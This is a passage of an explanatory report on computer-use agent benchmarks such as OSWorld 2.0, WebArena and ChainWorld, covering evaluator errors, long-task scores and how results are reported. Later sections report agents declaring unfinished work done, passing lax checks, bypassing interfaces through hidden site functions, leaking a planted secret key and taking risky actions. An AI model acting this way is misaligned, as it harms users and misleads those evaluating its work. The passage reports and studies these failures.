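Its corrected score would be about 73.2%. The agent didn't complete the broken tasks, so they don't count as successes. They would make up another 1.4% of the benchmark, and removing them would raise the score to about 74.2%. OSWorld had a higher rate of evaluator errors in the audit, 8 in 57 failures. At that rate, the errors would lower the agent's score by 4.2 points instead of 3.2.

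These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for wrong verdicts across all 150 runs is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the estimates for single benchmarks are much less certain. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The error rate may also be higher for stronger agents, because as genuine failures become rarer, valid work rejected by a faulty evaluator makes up a larger share of the recorded failures.

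Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena with four combinations of prompts and step limits, then reviewed the failures by hand. In each set of runs, they found between 9 and 14 successes that had been scored as failures. Counting these raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Across all four sets, 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10.0%) were successes, close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found. The correction added more points in this audit because the agent failed more tasks.

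Even after correction, GPT-5.5 scored at most 38.18%, while Operator's much older model had scored 58.1% on the full benchmark. Gan and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps and often saw the agent scroll back and forth or answer too early. Their harness and step limit probably explain much of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

### Passes that should have been failures

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs marked as failures, and Gan and colleagues corrected only failures, so neither audit could find false passes, which are runs that the evaluator accepted even though the agent had not done the task.

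The benchmarks sometimes pass agents that haven't done what the user asked. In one OSWorld task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that an agent could pass by shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10%, because the evaluator checks only that the zoom is below the initial 260%. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the data the user asked for. The original WebArena would pass this agent, but the repaired version fails it.

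None of these teams reports how common false passes are. For the agent that scores 70%, false passes would cancel out the 3.2 hidden points if they made up just 4.6% of its successes. As an agent's score rises, it has more successes that could be false and fewer failures that could be hidden successes.

Strict evaluators, broken tasks and changed websites therefore make scores understate what agents can do, by perhaps three or four points at a score of 70%. Lax evaluators inflate scores by an unknown amount. The comparison with people on OSWorld also gives agents an advantage, because they took the repaired test and the students took the faulty one. This advantage could easily be larger than GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points. The later scores of around 80% make it more likely that agents now do better than the students did, but if a retest raised the human score by ten points, as happened on WebArena,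 agents and people would score about the same.

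## Longer tasks in 2026: OSWorld 2.0, WebArena-Pro and the new gap

Most OSWorld tasks take a person a few minutes, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent can complete a task that takes an hour or more. XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a test with longer tasks, in June 2026. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that its 108 tasks would take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed about a fifth of them.

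### An expense claim in 493 steps

The tasks run on a desktop with office, video-editing and engineering software. XLANG Lab also hosts 31 websites for them, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and a bank. In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In six, the agent has to notice a problem and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts the task's designers supplied.

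In one task, a researcher asks the agent to claim expenses for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and a talk at Stanford. The agent began with the reimbursement policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense. It then searched the inbox for receipts and had to pick the right figure from each. One Airbnb receipt lists the nightly rate, service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The researcher's employee number appeared only in an earlier claim, which the agent opened at step 139. It checked the flights and accommodation against the bank account, wrote a short program to put its evidence into three documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim at step 492.

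The claim looked finished, but it had the wrong location for the daily allowance and was missing a few image attachments. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints passed, with no bonus for finishing, unlike in TheAgentCompany. The claim scored 0.76 but doesn't count as fully completed.

The team's own annotators designed about 90% of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials. The tasks therefore depend a good deal on what researchers think professional work involves, as they do in TheAgentCompany.

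OSWorld 2.0 has no human success rate. Two annotators gave a time range for each task, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. Two people worked through every task to check that it was possible, but this doesn't show how often a skilled worker would pass every checkpoint on the first try. The new gap is therefore between agents and a perfect score, whereas the original OSWorld compared agents with students.

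### The launch results

Agents could take up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%, at about $26 per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and just under $200 for GPT-5.5. On the tasks it failed, Opus 4.8 still earned about 43% of the credit on average.

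On WebArena-Pro, another 2026 benchmark with longer tasks, the best result was 37.0%.

More steps helped some agents but not others. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150 steps or 500. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, rose from 4.6% to 13.9%.

Yuan and colleagues also broke down full completion by the estimated human time:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
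|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the four models in this breakdown completed any of the 17 longest tasks. However, the breakdown leaves out Opus 4.8, and 17 tasks is a small sample. An agent with a 13% chance of completing each task would complete none of the 17 about 9% of the time.

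### How agents lose track

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents can operate programs and write code but lose track of the task as a whole. The agents drop requirements, miss new information, guess when they should ask, and rarely check their work properly.

In one task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in purchase orders under rules a manager posted in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

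In one visa application task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking for better evidence. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting, but it lost points because of a fault in the evaluator.

Missed updates and unasked questions can't explain most failures, because at most 16 tasks test for them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with mid-task changes, a higher share than they completed overall.

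Poor checking is far more common. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models, and people then verified the labels. By this count, GPT-5.5 stopped with work unfinished or not properly checked in 90 of its 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 86. Lack of steps or time seriously limited GPT-5.5 in only one run. It could usually have kept working but treated the task as done. Less than 7% of each model's activity went to recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

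The same labels suggest that the scores may be somewhat too low. In about 40% of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, a mismatch between the agent's work and the state the evaluator recorded may have contributed to the failure, for example because a login session had expired. This category is loose, and the figure doesn't mean that 40% of the verdicts are wrong, but it is a good reason to audit OSWorld 2.0 as others have audited the older benchmarks.

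Some short tasks are also hard for agents, for reasons unrelated to memory or checking. On a hotel-booking site, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts around the screen. A person can follow it with the mouse, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button was a few seconds earlier. By the team's cut-off, only 11.1% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a person under 30 minutes were easy for agents.

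### Do small errors simply compound?

Perhaps agents fail long tasks just because they have more chances to make a mistake. The median OSWorld 2.0 task is about 48 times as long as the median OSWorld task, so one could treat it as 48 two-minute tasks in a row. If an agent succeeded at each of them 83.5% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing them all would be

0.835^48 ≈ 0.00017, or about 0.02%

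Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, roughly a thousand times as many. Under the same assumptions, that would require a 96.8% success rate on each two-minute piece.

The results by task length don't fit this model either. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the shortest tasks and 19% of the next group, and its success rate dropped sharply only on tasks longer than 137 minutes. If errors simply compounded, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 24% would fall to about 6%.

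The pieces of a long task are probably easier than separate OSWorld tasks. Copying a total from a receipt is one small action, while a typical OSWorld task requires the agent to interpret new instructions and pass a separate evaluation. An agent can also correct an early mistake before the end of a long task. Success probably depends on the kind of task too, so an agent may get everything right in one workflow and have no chance in another.

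*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It joins OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks that one person might plausibly do in a single session, and keeps the original evaluators. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 15% of the chains when it received all the instructions at once and 31% when it received them one task at a time.

The compounding model overestimates scores here. An agent that succeeds at 80% of separate tasks, about what the leading models score on OSWorld, should complete 64% of two-task chains and 41% of four-task chains. Given all the instructions at once, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

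GPT-5.5 also did worse on the individual tasks. It completed 49% of them when it had all the instructions at once and 63% when they came one at a time. Some of this drop could be due to task selection, since the chains use only 189 of OSWorld's tasks. But it is large enough to suggest that a longer session makes each task harder, which a fixed error rate doesn't account for.

The failures that Siu and colleagues classified look much like those on OSWorld 2.0. In 60% of the classified failures, the agent produced roughly the right file or output but with a wrong value or format. When tasks came one at a time, in 15% of the failures the agent declared a later task done after at most one action.

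### Scores since June

Agents improved quickly over the following months. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark's development, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion, more than twice the best launch result. According to Snorkel AI (2026), Anthropic used OSWorld 2.0 to evaluate Claude Fable 5.1, which it launched at the start of September. Steel, which tracks published results, lists Fable 5.1 at a 77.9% partial score and 41.7% full completion, but notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from the same week, reports a partial score of 72.6% on the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

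| Agent | Conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI's listing | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's lower listing | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's higher listing | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | Not listed | 72.6% |

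These scores don't make a reliable ranking. Snorkel AI lists every setting of Opus 5 twice without explaining why, and the two full-completion scores for each setting differ by 3 to 13 points. They may come from different versions of the benchmark. Steel reports that an August release changed tasks and grading, and Yuan and colleagues warn that only scores from the same release are comparable. Even the lower Opus 5 score is well above the June record, so agents have probably improved a good deal, but these figures don't show whether Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 is better.

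Snorkel AI has no OSWorld 2.0 scores for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it lists pass rates of 46.9% and 47.5% for them on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. But agents can do much of that work with commands and code. Only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

### Partial scores and full completion

Companies and critics have described results on this benchmark very differently, partly by choosing different scores. In its announcement, OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% "at roughly 40 minutes per task", and identifies this as a partial score only in a table further down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the model could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Forty minutes is well below the 1.6 hours that annotators estimated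 for people, but it comes from a simulation of response times and is averaged over all tasks, including those the agent didn't finish.

Steelman Labs, which is developing a different kind of computer-use agent, wrote in *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) that the best model completed "only 20.6%" of the tasks. It left out the same model's partial score of 54.8%.

Leaderboards also differ in which score they report. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows only partial scores, while Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion. A reader could therefore see the same Opus 4.8 run scored at 54.8% on Yutori's site and 20.6% on Epoch AI's.

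Both numbers are correct, but each can mislead. The agent earned 76% of the points on the expense claim, but that doesn't mean it saved the researcher 76% of the work, because someone still had to find the errors in a claim that had already been submitted. Full completion gives the same score to an agent that missed one of 27 checkpoints and an agent that did nothing. Publishing both numbers, as Meta did for its Muse Spark 1.3 model (32.0% full, 66.9% partial), solves most of the problem.

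Steelman Labs also argues that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface because they are bad at using it, and that larger models and more computation are a "dead end". The first claim fits GPT-5.5, which relied mainly on code, files or hidden website functions in 77 of 108 runs, but not Opus 4.7, which did so in only 15 and usually worked through the interface or combined it with code. The second claim looks wrong so far, because general-purpose models have scored well above 20.6% since July, even on the less favourable listings.

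### Side effects that the score leaves out

Yuan and colleagues added eight checks for harmful side effects to some of the tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent has to finish a healthcare programming project and upload it to GitLab. The researchers had planted fake passwords and keys in the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw one file of credentials and dismissed it as irrelevant, then uploaded another file that contained a secret key. It received full marks for the task. In a real project, anyone with access to the repository could have used that key.

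Another agent had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk and risked crashing the system. A third kept force-closing the office software and ignored its prompts to recover unsaved documents. The paper describes cases like these but gives no overall failure rate for the eight checks.

GPT-5.5 bypassed the normal interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, for example by changing system settings or killing programs. In the hotel task with the drifting advertisement, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found a hidden function that opens the checkout page, and called it through the user's logged-in session. It earned full marks without selecting the room on the page. Some shortcuts are harmless and may save the user time, but on a real site this one could skip a warning or confirmation that the owner meant users to see.

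A completion score can't reveal these problems because the evaluator compares the result with a list of what the user wanted. An agent that uploads the project with the key still in it satisfies that list as well as one that removes the key first. The eight checks also cover only part of the risk, because none of them tests whether a malicious email or web page could trick the agent into working for someone else.

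Results from OpenAI show that models with similar completion scores can differ widely in how often they misbehave. In September 2026, the company published results from an internal test made up of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%, all without the extra safeguards that OpenAI normally gives its customers. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, the same three models had partial scores of 72.6%, 70.2% and 65.7%. OpenAI designed the safety test and its own model came first, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Even so, Sol misbehaved about nine times as often as Astra, while its completion score was only about seven points lower.
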